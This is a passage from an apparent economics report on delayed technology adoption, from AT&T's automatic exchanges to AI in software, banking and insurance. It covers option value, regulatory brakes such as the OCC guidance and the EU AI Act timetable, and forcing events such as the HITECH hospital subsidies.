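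Several pressures, most of them from growth, pushed AT&T to automate in the late 1910s. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the connections. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Operators in large cities had to pass calls between more switchboards, and service got slower and less accurate. Across the industry, the number of calls rose about sixfold between 1902 and 1937 and the number of telephones about tenfold. AT&T's need for operators grew even faster than its network, and by 1930 one observer warned that it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. The company also complained of rising wages. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities with tighter labour markets for young women automated earlier, which suggests that the shortage came from AT&T's own demand for operators.

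The machines had improved too. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic equipment gave no better service than operators and saved little money. The machines took more than another decade to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 the company began recommending them for large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators.

The early machines were no better than human operators, so it is hard to call all of the first thirty years of delay inertia. Some of it does look like inertia, though. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Strowger offered his invention to AT&T's Bell companies and they did not reply. Their managers valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked making customers do the dialling. Meanwhile, some small independent companies were already using Strowger's switches in rural exchanges that could not staff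 a switchboard around the clock.

The spread of dial service over the next sixty years is easier to explain. Savings rose with roughly the square of an exchange's size, so large cities gained far more than small towns. By 1940, 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, against 79 per cent of the next fifty, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of the rest. As in the threshold model, each of the company's exchanges switched once its own gain covered the cost, and that gain grew as the town grew and the machines improved.

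AT&T was a monopoly whose regulators limited its profit to a percentage of its capital. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this rule, if anything, encouraged it to buy machines, since more capital could justify higher prices. They are less sure what effect competition would have had. State-owned services took from 1912 to 1976 to finish the same change in Britain, and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, so the long delay was not unique to AT&T or its regulators.

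### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also makes it hard to tell whether a technology is working. Suppose a firm's 100 staff produce 100 units a year, and for one year the firm takes ten of them off their normal work to redesign its processes and clean up its records. Output falls to 90, and a statistician who divides output by staff reports a 10 per cent fall in productivity. This calculation leaves out the redesigned process, an asset that took ten people a year to build. Two years later the same 100 staff produce 115 units. The statistician now reports a large rise in productivity and attributes none of it to the earlier investment.

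Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the effect after the shape of the line, which dips and then climbs. In their model, official figures understate productivity growth in the early years of a general purpose technology and overstate it later. Correcting for this with American data on computer hardware and software put the level of productivity 15.9 per cent above the official one at the end of 2017. The figure depends on how much unseen investment the model infers. In a 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for AI and found the effects "small but growing".

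A dip in productivity can also be real. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted industrial AI lost productivity at first and gained later. The researchers attribute the loss to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement", and they observed some of that adjustment directly, as adopters held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Later, the early adopters grew faster than other firms on average. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* reports that this growth included employment.

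The later gains went to firms that had got through the dip, so a firm deciding whether to start should not expect the average survivor's result. Older firms struggled most, especially those that dropped their structured management practices in the process, according to a summary of the study by McElheran and colleagues. The data also end before ChatGPT appeared. Giving a clerk a chatbot disrupts work much less than installing a new system on a production line, so it may cause no dip, and perhaps little gain.

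Profits at large listed companies follow a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Yu and colleagues scored AI use in company filings from 1 to 5 and compared each firm with itself over time. Outside the technology sector, profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when a firm used AI in particular products or processes (a score of 3) than when it showed no sign of use, and 12.6 points higher when AI was central to the business. Technology firms showed no dip in margins.

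The dip shrinks and loses statistical significance after controlling for conditions in each sector each year. The gain remains, but it is suspiciously large. The average margin in the whole sample was about 12 per cent, so the estimate, taken literally, implies that deep use of AI doubled a typical firm's profitability. The firms that expected to gain most were probably the most aggressive adopters, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They also found almost no link between AI use and capital spending. Most firms rent AI and pay staff to fit it into their operations. Accountants deduct both costs from the current year's profit, so a firm can be building something valuable while its accounts show only a cost.

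### When one stage of the work speeds up

In software development, AI has transformed one stage of the process while the others have stayed as they were. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share their work. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

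| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. This comparison slightly exaggerates how much of the gain was lost between coding and release. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, which is a fairer comparison but still far more than the rise in releases.

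Demirer and colleagues explain it by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, test it and decide whether to publish it, and faster writing gives them more to review. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can stand in for the other, at 0.25. That is low. To see what it implies, take a product with two equally important stages, and let A be the work AI does at one and H the work people do at the other, each starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

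Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. Increasing A tenfold raises output by 26 per cent, and further increases add almost nothing. If H doubles along with A, output doubles.

A software firm in this position has moved its bottleneck from writing code to checking it. It could shift programmers to reviewing and releasing code, as Demirer suggested to Eastwood, or use AI for some of that work too. Either change would be a reorganisation, and the gain from the coding tool depends on making one.

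More releases may not mean more useful software. New apps multiplied on Apple's store and Google's Chrome store from mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where an insurer would see its gains.

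Other kinds of work show a similar pattern. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on generative AI and found productivity gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, and generally less where researchers observed ordinary use. Companies often changed little about how they worked, even when individuals became more productive. Over 70 per cent of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, which depend least on other people's work.

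### The option value of waiting

A firm may decline a technology because the cost of reorganising would make it unprofitable, but it can also have good reason to delay a profitable one. Suppose a project costs 100 now and returns 180 with probability 0.6 or 60 with probability 0.4. The average return is 132, so starting now is worth 32, and by the usual rule of investing when the expected return exceeds the cost, the firm should go ahead.

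But suppose that within a year the firm will learn which case it is in, perhaps because a similar firm will have finished the same project. It then invests only if the news is good, and makes 80. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, waiting is worth

0.6 × (180 − 100) / 1.1 = 43.6

which is 11.6 more than starting now. That difference is the option value of waiting: what a firm gains by delaying a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until it knows more. It has two parts. The firm avoids a 40 per cent chance of losing 40, which is worth 16, and gives up 4.4 because any success comes a year late.

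The result is sensitive to the circumstances, as the table shows.

| Circumstances | Start now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 32 | 43.6 |
| Waiting also loses customers worth 15 today | 32 | 28.6 |
| The vendor refunds 30 if the project goes badly | 44 | 43.6 |
| The firm learns nothing by waiting | 32 | 29.1 |
| A trial costing 3 gives the answer at once | 45 | 43.6 |

If the firm would lose more than 11.6 by waiting, starting now becomes the better choice. The obvious sources of such a loss are competitors and a backlog that grows while the firm waits. A partial refund is also enough to make starting now slightly better. This helps to explain why chatbots, which a firm can cancel the next month, spread so much faster than rebuilt claims systems, which can take a year of staff time that the firm cannot get back.

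Firms rarely know the probabilities, and a manager who wants to delay can always choose some that favour delay. The example is more useful for finding out what a manager would have to believe for waiting to make sense. If nobody can say what the firm will learn in the next year, the option to wait is worth nothing.

### Waiting for something better, and waiting for each other

Even a firm with no doubts about a project may wait because it expects the technology to improve. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that faster progress can slow adoption, because buyers who expect today's version to be out of date soon may sensibly hold off. In the example, if the project's cost will fall from 100 to 80 next year, waiting is worth (132 − 80)/1.1 = 47.3, even if the firm learns nothing in the meantime.

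Rosenberg's argument seems to fit AI well, since METR's time horizons are doubling every few months. But a firm that always followed it would wait for ever, because a better model is always on the way. A firm should wait only while the next year's improvement is worth more to it than a year of using what it has. Much of the spending also goes on things that a better model does not make obsolete. Expected improvement gives an insurer good reason to delay building elaborate workarounds for a model's mistakes, since it may have to throw them away within a year, but little reason to delay cleaning its claims records, which any future model will need.

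Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman also argue for going slowly, but because a new technology might cause serious harm that nobody can foresee. In their model, which Yu and colleagues summarise, many sectors decide when to adopt a transformative technology. If all adopt at once and a disaster follows, many cannot escape the damage. If a few adopt first, everyone learns from their experience, and confidence grows with each year that passes without a disaster. The best path therefore starts slowly and speeds up. When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because more could be lost.

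Acemoglu and Lensman ask what pace of adoption would be best for society, which is a different question from why firms are slow. A firm bears only part of the harm from a disaster, and in their model firms that ignore the rest adopt too fast. The argument therefore supports rules that slow adoption more than it supports the idea that cautious firms are following this reasoning.

Firms can also get stuck because each is waiting for the others. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), for technologies that are worth more when others use them too. Suppose two insurers exchange claims with each other. If both move to a new automated format, each gains 10, but if only one moves, it loses 15. The first to move needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that the other will follow, since at 60 per cent the expected gain (10 × 0.6) equals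 the expected loss (15 × 0.4). If each is only half sure, neither moves, although both would be better off if they both did.

Farrell and Saloner showed that this result depends on each firm's uncertainty about the other. If each insurer knows that the other would gain from the change, both will switch. Talking can therefore help when both favour the change, though in their model it can make things worse when they disagree. Most uses of AI inside a firm do not depend on what other firms do, so this kind of waiting should matter mainly where software at one firm has to work with software at another. Each firm in such a group is acting reasonably, and the inertia exists only in the group as a whole.

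### Telling reasoned waiting from inertia

A firm with a reason to wait behaves differently from one that is simply not acting, though both report that they have not adopted the technology. AT&T's records show what it did while it waited to adopt automatic telephone exchanges. From 1907 it ran almost continuous laboratory tests, field studies and cost comparisons. It watched the independent companies' automatic exchanges and learned from those it bought. When the figures favoured automatic exchanges, it recommended them first for the places that would gain most. A firm that is waiting for information ought to spend something to get it and act when it arrives.

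The order in which firms adopt a technology also helps show why they wait. If they wait because it does not yet pay for them, those with the most to gain should adopt first, as the largest cities did. The evidence from American manufacturing is less clear. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that 22.8 per cent of plants used at least some AI in 2021. Larger plants used it more, as did those with structured management and recent systems such as cloud computing, but a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its use. Managers' most common reasons for not using AI were its cost and having no use for it.

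McElheran and colleagues take the finding on productivity as a sign that organisational readiness is a key barrier. That interpretation is compatible with either explanation. A plant without cloud computing would have to spend more to adopt AI, so it may be right to wait, even if the earlier decisions that left it without cloud computing were mistakes.

Managers can make the distinction clearer by writing down in advance what would change their minds. An insurer might record that it will start once a model handles 98 per cent of a fixed set of old claims correctly, or once the system costs less than $6 million. If a model passes the test and the insurer then raises a new objection, the original reason was probably not the real one. One new objection may be fair, since passing a test can reveal problems nobody had thought of, but by the third, inertia is the more likely explanation.

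In the worked example, a trial that settles the question at once is better than waiting if it costs less than 4.4. Many AI trials are that cheap relative to the project they inform, so a firm that turns one down needs a reason other than cost, such as the risk of exposing customers' data.

### Skills that come only from use

Waiting is most dangerous when the firm can learn what it needs only by using the technology. A year's delay then brings no new information, and in the example it lowers the project's value from 32 to 29.1. The true loss may be larger. Suppose an insurer needs to run an AI claims process for two years before it works well. If the insurer starts in 2028 and a rival started in 2026, the insurer's process will work well only in 2030, two years after the rival's, and its profits will dip while the rival's are recovering.

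How much this matters depends on whether experience can move between firms, and it often can. Once architects had learned to design electric factories, a manufacturer that electrified late could hire one. In Mansfield's study, railways that started late converted to diesel faster than the pioneers had. AT&T turned its early conversions into a standard procedure, so later conversions started with the experience gained from earlier ones, though that experience stayed within the company.

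A firm can buy general skill in using AI, and new models require less of it. The insurer has to learn for itself which of its claims a model gets wrong, because no vendor or consultant has seen enough of them. It can do so without handing over any decisions, by running the model alongside its staff and recording where their answers differ. It can do this while it waits for the price of the full system to fall, and the record will still be useful if it buys a different model.

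## Regulation, liability and accountability as brakes on adoption

An insurer that has learned where a model goes wrong may still not let it settle a claim, because regulators and courts will hold the insurer responsible for every decision, whether a person or a model made it. This kind of caution seems to affect how extensively firms use AI more than whether they adopt it. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England surveyed firms with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86 per cent of the 196 firms that responded used AI. Among the 105 that completed the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy.

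Regulation is an obvious explanation, but the word covers several kinds of rule, which put costs on different people and discourage different uses.

### How rules slow a firm

Some products need a regulator's approval before sale. In the United States, software that diagnoses disease generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. Gathering the evidence takes the maker time and money, so hospitals get the software later and pay more for it. Software that only writes up a doctor's notes usually needs no clearance, so the rule encourages hospitals to adopt AI for paperwork rather than diagnosis.

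Banks have to validate many of their models themselves. Staff who did not build a model check its design, data and results before the bank relies on it, and periodically afterwards. Much of the cost is the same whether a model serves ten thousand customers or ten million, so the burden is greatest for small banks and for minor uses at large ones.

A duty to explain decisions falls mainly on lenders. American law entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the rejection. A language model can write a fluent explanation based on reasons that played no part in the decision, so the lender needs another way to establish the actual reasons. The cheapest solution is often to use the language model to collect and summarise documents and leave the decision to a simpler scoring model or a person.

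The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right, with exceptions such as explicit consent, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. When a firm employs a human reviewer to comply, the reviewer's time limits the savings from automation. If a case used to take a handler twenty minutes and reviewing the model's answer takes four, the firm can save at most 80 per cent of the handler's time, however good the model becomes. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, doubt the value of such reviews and think it more important to retain overall accountability.

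Confidentiality and supplier rules create work for both parties to a contract. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), an American trade body, describes official guidance that covers planning, due diligence, negotiation, monitoring and termination for each supplier. A chatbot with no access to customer records is easy to approve but can do little of a bank's core work. In the British survey, 40 per cent of respondents named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on using other companies' AI. Even so, third-party systems made up 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35 per cent two years earlier.

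Britain's senior managers regime makes named executives personally answerable for parts of a firm's business. An executive who approves an AI system risks their career if it fails, while shareholders receive most of the gain if it works. The executive will therefore tend to approve fewer systems than shareholders would like. The risk to the executive is greatest with an autonomous system, because no employee made the system's decisions.

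Licensing rules slow adoption by established firms because they keep new competitors out. An incumbent that waits loses fewer customers, so it has less reason to act now when it could learn more by delaying. Its customers get slower or more expensive service as a result.

### Controls that grow with autonomy

A hypothetical large bank handles 200,000 complaints a year at $40 each, or $8 million in total, and a hypothetical small bank handles 20,000 at the same unit cost. Each can use a language model to draft replies, to settle simple complaints within fixed rules, or to settle most complaints on its own. These uses cut the cost of complaints by 20, 40 and 70 per cent respectively. The controls on each use cost the small bank half as much as they cost the large one.

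| Use of the model | Large bank's yearly saving | Large bank's controls | Large bank's net gain | Small bank's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies | $1.6m | $0.4m | $1.2m | −$0.04m |
| Settles simple complaints | $3.2m | $1.2m | $2.0m | −$0.28m |
| Settles most complaints alone | $5.6m | $4.4m | $1.2m | −$1.64m |

If they didn't have to pay for the required controls, both banks would choose the deepest use of AI. The same rules limit the large bank to simple complaints and keep the small bank from adopting AI at all. The small bank's position would change if a supplier validated one system for fifty such banks and divided the cost between them.

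### American model-risk rules in late 2026

From 2011, American banks validated their models under guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The new guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance, but the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

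The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads the applicant's documents. Banks that use such a language model must still meet general expectations about risk management and governance, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, but the guidance no longer describes how to do so.

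The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, following a recent executive order. It says examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new regulatory expectations for banks.

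State agencies, however, also supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), Pape reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. A state-chartered bank planning a system that will run for five years has to guess which of these approaches will prevail.

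### A complaints system from proposal to approval

Suppose the head of complaints at a national bank wants a language model that reads each complaint, looks up the account, drafts a reply and pays refunds of up to $50. Following the OCC's framework, the bank begins by writing down what the system may and may not do, which records it can open, and when it must hand a case to a person. It forbids the system to close accounts or reject fraud claims.

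Next, the bank assesses what would happen if the system failed. The OCC bases this assessment on consequences, not technical sophistication, and notes that a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. A mistaken refund costs the bank at most $50. A letter wrongly refusing compensation is harder to put right, because some customers will give up. The bank therefore leaves refusals to staff. A handler will approve every letter before it goes out ("human in the loop"), while for refunds, staff will watch the system at work and be able to stop it ("human on the loop").

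A team outside the project then tests the model on 5,000 closed complaints. Rare, serious mistakes, such as failing to notice that a customer is alleging discrimination, matter more than its average accuracy. Lawyers negotiate what the supplier may do with customers' letters. The bank names an executive to answer for the system, records it in an inventory, and rehearses switching it off so that staff can take over. A committee then approves the drafting tool for all complaints and the refunds for one region.

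A sensible bank would do much of this without a regulator. Supervision mostly adds paperwork, independent checking and repetition. The bank may reassess the system whenever it changes materially, and suppliers release new models every few months. It might therefore stay on an older model, so its overhang would persist even after it adopts the technology.

If the same bank used the model for lending decisions, it would also have to explain each refusal and show that the model did not discriminate unlawfully. Handling complaints is an easier place to start, but few British firms do even that. In the Bank of England survey, 16 per cent of respondents used agents for automated customer communications. No more than 9 per cent expected to use them within a year for sensitive work such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

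### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life or health insurance. The credit category exempts software for detecting financial fraud, and an ordinary complaints assistant is not on the high-risk list. This gives a bank a reason to use AI in fraud detection and complaints before lending.

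These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education or access to essential services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
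| AI built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The stated reason was that the standards firms needed to apply the rules were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, so firms still have duties under its other parts. The EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement role on the same date, according to ComplexDiscovery.

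The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to a system already in service when they begin only if its design later changes significantly, though the rules are stricter for public authorities. A lender therefore has some incentive to introduce a credit model before the duties begin in December 2027 and then leave it alone. The Act could speed up adoption while discouraging the later changes that would let firms make fuller use of AI.

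### Privacy laws and hospital records

The best-known causal evidence on regulation and adoption concerns medical records, not AI. In 2009 the economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied whether state privacy laws affected American hospitals' adoption of electronic records. The laws might have encouraged adoption by reassuring patients, or discouraged it by stopping hospitals from exchanging records, which is one of the main advantages of electronic records. Because only some states restricted what hospitals could disclose, and the laws changed at different times, Miller and Tucker could compare hospitals under different rules. They found that the laws reduced the number of hospitals adopting electronic records by up to a quarter.

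States do not pass privacy laws at random. People who distrust electronic records might both vote for such laws and discourage their local hospital from going digital. Miller and Tucker therefore also used sign-ups to the national Do Not Call list, which blocks telemarketing calls, to predict which states would have privacy laws, and got a similar result. This helps only if dislike of telemarketing is related to hospitals' decisions only through the law. That is uncertain, because people who hate sales calls may also object to electronic medical records.

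The figure of a quarter should not be applied to AI. It came largely from hospitals losing the ability to exchange records with each other, whereas a hospital's chatbot works about as well whether or not other hospitals have one. The study also measured only whether hospitals adopted records systems, not how extensively they used them.

A later study by Miller and Tucker, on liability, is more relevant to AI. It found that hospitals were about a third less likely to adopt electronic records after states made such records easier to use in court. A digital record shows who knew what and when, which can help a patient's lawyer as much as a doctor. An AI agent that logs every step leaves a fuller trail, and bank supervisors encourage banks to keep these logs.

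Studies of AI itself rarely have such a strong design. In an experiment with more than a thousand American managers, reported in 2019, Yong Suk Lee and colleagues showed information about possible AI regulation to a randomly chosen group. Managers who saw it said they were less likely to adopt AI. The experiment measured intentions under rules that did not yet exist, and managers may behave differently once their competitors have adopted AI.

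### Regulation, age or size

Banks and hospitals are also large and old, and many depend on software that predates the internet, any of which could explain their shallow use of AI even if regulation had no effect. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 81 per cent of the financial firms it surveyed were adopting AI, and that fintechs, newer companies built around software, were ahead of incumbents. Fintechs are regulated too, so their lead is some evidence against regulation being the main brake. But many hold narrower licences than banks and avoid the most heavily supervised activities, so lighter rules, newer systems or both could explain their lead.

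Comparing different tasks at the same firms is more informative, because age, size and old software are held constant. In the British survey, 80 per cent of firms used agents to support decisions, 46 per cent let them act within predefined rules, and 22 per cent gave them conditional autonomy, with a person approving certain actions. Agents for coding and office productivity were the most common, and customer-facing agents were rarer. Something about the task is therefore holding firms back, but it could be the consequences of a mistake or the model's unreliability as easily as a rule. Programmers, whose work is lightly regulated, also give coding agents much less independence than the agents could probably handle.

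The April 2026 change makes a cleaner test possible. If the old guidance was slowing banks' use of generative AI, that use should now speed up relative to that of insurers, which the guidance never covered. The OCC's November framework allows a similar comparison between national and state-chartered banks. Both tests would be imperfect because bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS, and better models arrived throughout the year.

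### Caution and cover

The argument for caution is that an automated system makes the same mistake with every customer in the same position. Human complaints handlers make different mistakes, so a customer can often get a better answer by calling back. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no modern AI, shows how much harm a repeated error can do. From 2015 the government automatically compared income records to claim debts from people who had received welfare payments. It unlawfully pursued more than 400,000 people before abandoning the scheme, which a royal commission condemned in 2023. Refunds could not undo the distress, and some people had died before they could be repaid.

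Firms also face more lawsuits. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage. Few people used generative AI in 2021, so the growth started from a low base. But a bank that cannot insure a risk has to bear it, which adds to the cost of adoption even if no regulator intervenes.

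There is also evidence that firms blame rules for delays the rules do not require. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that British firms that responded to regulators said current frameworks did not block safe adoption, though they wanted practical guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association argued in 2025 that clearer model-risk guidance would reduce barriers to AI, yet called the old guidance an effective foundation. Both statements carry some weight because the industry has a strong incentive to complain about its rules.

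Firms sometimes believe a rule is stricter than it is. In 2025 the OCC clarified that community banks did not need to validate their models every year, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. A small bank that paid for yearly validation was doing more than the rules required. Its caution may have been reasonable, since examiners have wide discretion and a bank that does too much rarely gets into trouble. The OCC seems to have recognised this, because it added that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models.

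The British survey gives another reason for doubt. Although 94 per cent of firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. A firm that denies its agents autonomy because of its regulator ought at least to monitor the agents it has. A manager who blames regulation should be able to name the rule and say which use it prevents. If the manager can say only that the regulator "wouldn't like it", the firm could ask the regulator whether that is true.

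### Rules that speed adoption

Rules can also bring adoption forward by reducing uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects a system to earn $500,000, before allowing for the risk that a supervisor forces it to withdraw the system. Withdrawal would cost $2 million. If the bank puts the risk at 30 per cent, the expected loss from withdrawal is $600,000 and the project is not worthwhile. If clear guidance cuts the risk to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to $100,000 and the project is worthwhile, even though the technology and the controls are the same.

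In 2016 Idris Adjerid and colleagues studied American state laws on health information exchanges, the networks through which hospitals share patients' records. Privacy rules alone tended to reduce the number of exchanges. But among states that offered incentives to create exchanges, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working ones, and exchanges in those states reported less concern about privacy. The consent requirement seems to have helped by settling an argument that would otherwise have delayed the exchanges, though only when combined with incentives.

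Financial regulators are attempting something similar. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from schemes in which firms test AI under the regulator's supervision, and its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for agents. But the lawyer David Rundle argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the published examples reveal little about what the regulator expects, which leaves senior managers unsure what they will be held accountable for.

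American supervisors have also begun to treat delay as a risk. In December 2025 the OCC warned that too little investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance", according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). In August 2026 the OCC (2026) revised its policies to give banks more certainty about when it will criticise them or take enforcement action. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap the recent limits on examiners' criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. A bank that relies on the new policy therefore has to consider whether the policy will outlast the present administration.

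Regulatory certainty speeds adoption only if firms expect it to last. The OCC calls its framework a living document and expects to change it. The EU postponed its main deadline by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, less than a week before it was due to take effect. A lender that had its credit model ready for the original date had paid for compliance earlier than it needed to, while one that had done nothing lost little. Both may be slower to prepare for the new deadline as a result.

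## Forcing events: when outside pressure brings adoption about

Outside pressure to adopt a technology can come from a regulator's deadline, a penalty, an expiring subsidy or an epidemic. People who expect firms to catch up with AI quickly often rely on such an event, so it helps to know how to recognise one and how much past events achieved.

### What makes an event forcing

The earlier definition of a forcing event can be made exact for a single firm. Let A be the cost of adopting over some period, minus what the technology would save or earn. A includes the value of waiting that the firm gives up by adopting, so A is 11.6 in the earlier example, where waiting was worth 11.6 more than starting. Let R be the cost of the cheapest way to refuse. While R is below A, the firm does not adopt. An outside event is forcing if it pushes R above A by a date the firm cannot change. An expiring subsidy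 counts too, because a firm that refuses gives up the money.

Suppose a tax office announces that from January it will charge businesses $40 a month for filing on paper. Over three years, filing software would cost a café $1,500 and save it $600 of bookkeeping, so the net cost of adopting, A, is $900. Paying the charge would cost $1,440, so the café buys the software. But if a local accountant offers to do the filing for $700 over the same period, the cost of not adopting, R, falls to $700 and the café doesn't buy the software. The same charge can therefore force one business to adopt but not another, depending on the alternatives each has.

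Ordinary competition also raises the cost of refusing, but usually gradually and without a deadline. An insurer whose rival settles claims faster may lose a few customers a year, and it can cut its prices while it decides. A crisis can frighten managers without changing the cost of either choice. If a rival collapses and the insurer's board orders an AI system the following week, the board may have learned nothing new about A or R. A chief executive's order that every team must use AI by June sets a deadline, but the chief executive can move it, so the firm as a whole can still refuse.

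A wave of adoption after an event is weak evidence that the event caused it, since some firms would have adopted anyway, as in the earlier example of five firms. A claim that an event was forcing should therefore pass a test with two parts:

- Adoption is higher among firms that faced the event than among comparable firms that did not.
- The extra adoption lasts after the pressure ends.

The second part of the test helps to distinguish firms that found the technology worth having from firms that only complied. It works best for technologies that cost something to keep using. A shop that has bought a card reader has little reason to remove it, so finding it still on the counter is weak evidence that the shop values it. The test also needs repeating over time, because if the firms that escaped the event adopt two years later anyway, the event only brought adoption forward by two years.

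### Subsidies and penalties for hospital records

In 2009 fewer than one American hospital in ten had a fully electronic system for documenting patient care. That February, Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which offered hospitals and doctors up to $27 billion for using electronic records. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. A qualifying hospital received a full payment in its first year, then 75, 50 and 25 per cent of that amount. Hospitals that started in 2014 or later received less from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. From October 2014, Medicare also reduced the yearly rise in its rates for hospitals that still did not qualify. Waiting therefore cost a hospital part of the subsidy at first,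 and later some of its ordinary income.

Only short-term acute care hospitals could claim the full subsidy, so in 2017 Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used other kinds of hospital as a comparison group. They compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, using data from 2008 to 2015. The table gives the percentage of each group that adopted electronic records per year, as reported in the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

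| Hospitals | Before the payments | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adoption sped up among eligible hospitals by about 8 percentage points a year more than among ineligible ones, so HITECH seems to pass the first part of the test easily. But the two groups were not very alike. The ineligible hospitals had adopted almost nothing before 2009, perhaps because the available systems did not suit them, and might have lagged in any case. The comparison could also understate HITECH's effect. If the subsidies led to better products and more trained installers, they caused some of the 3.2-point rise among ineligible hospitals.

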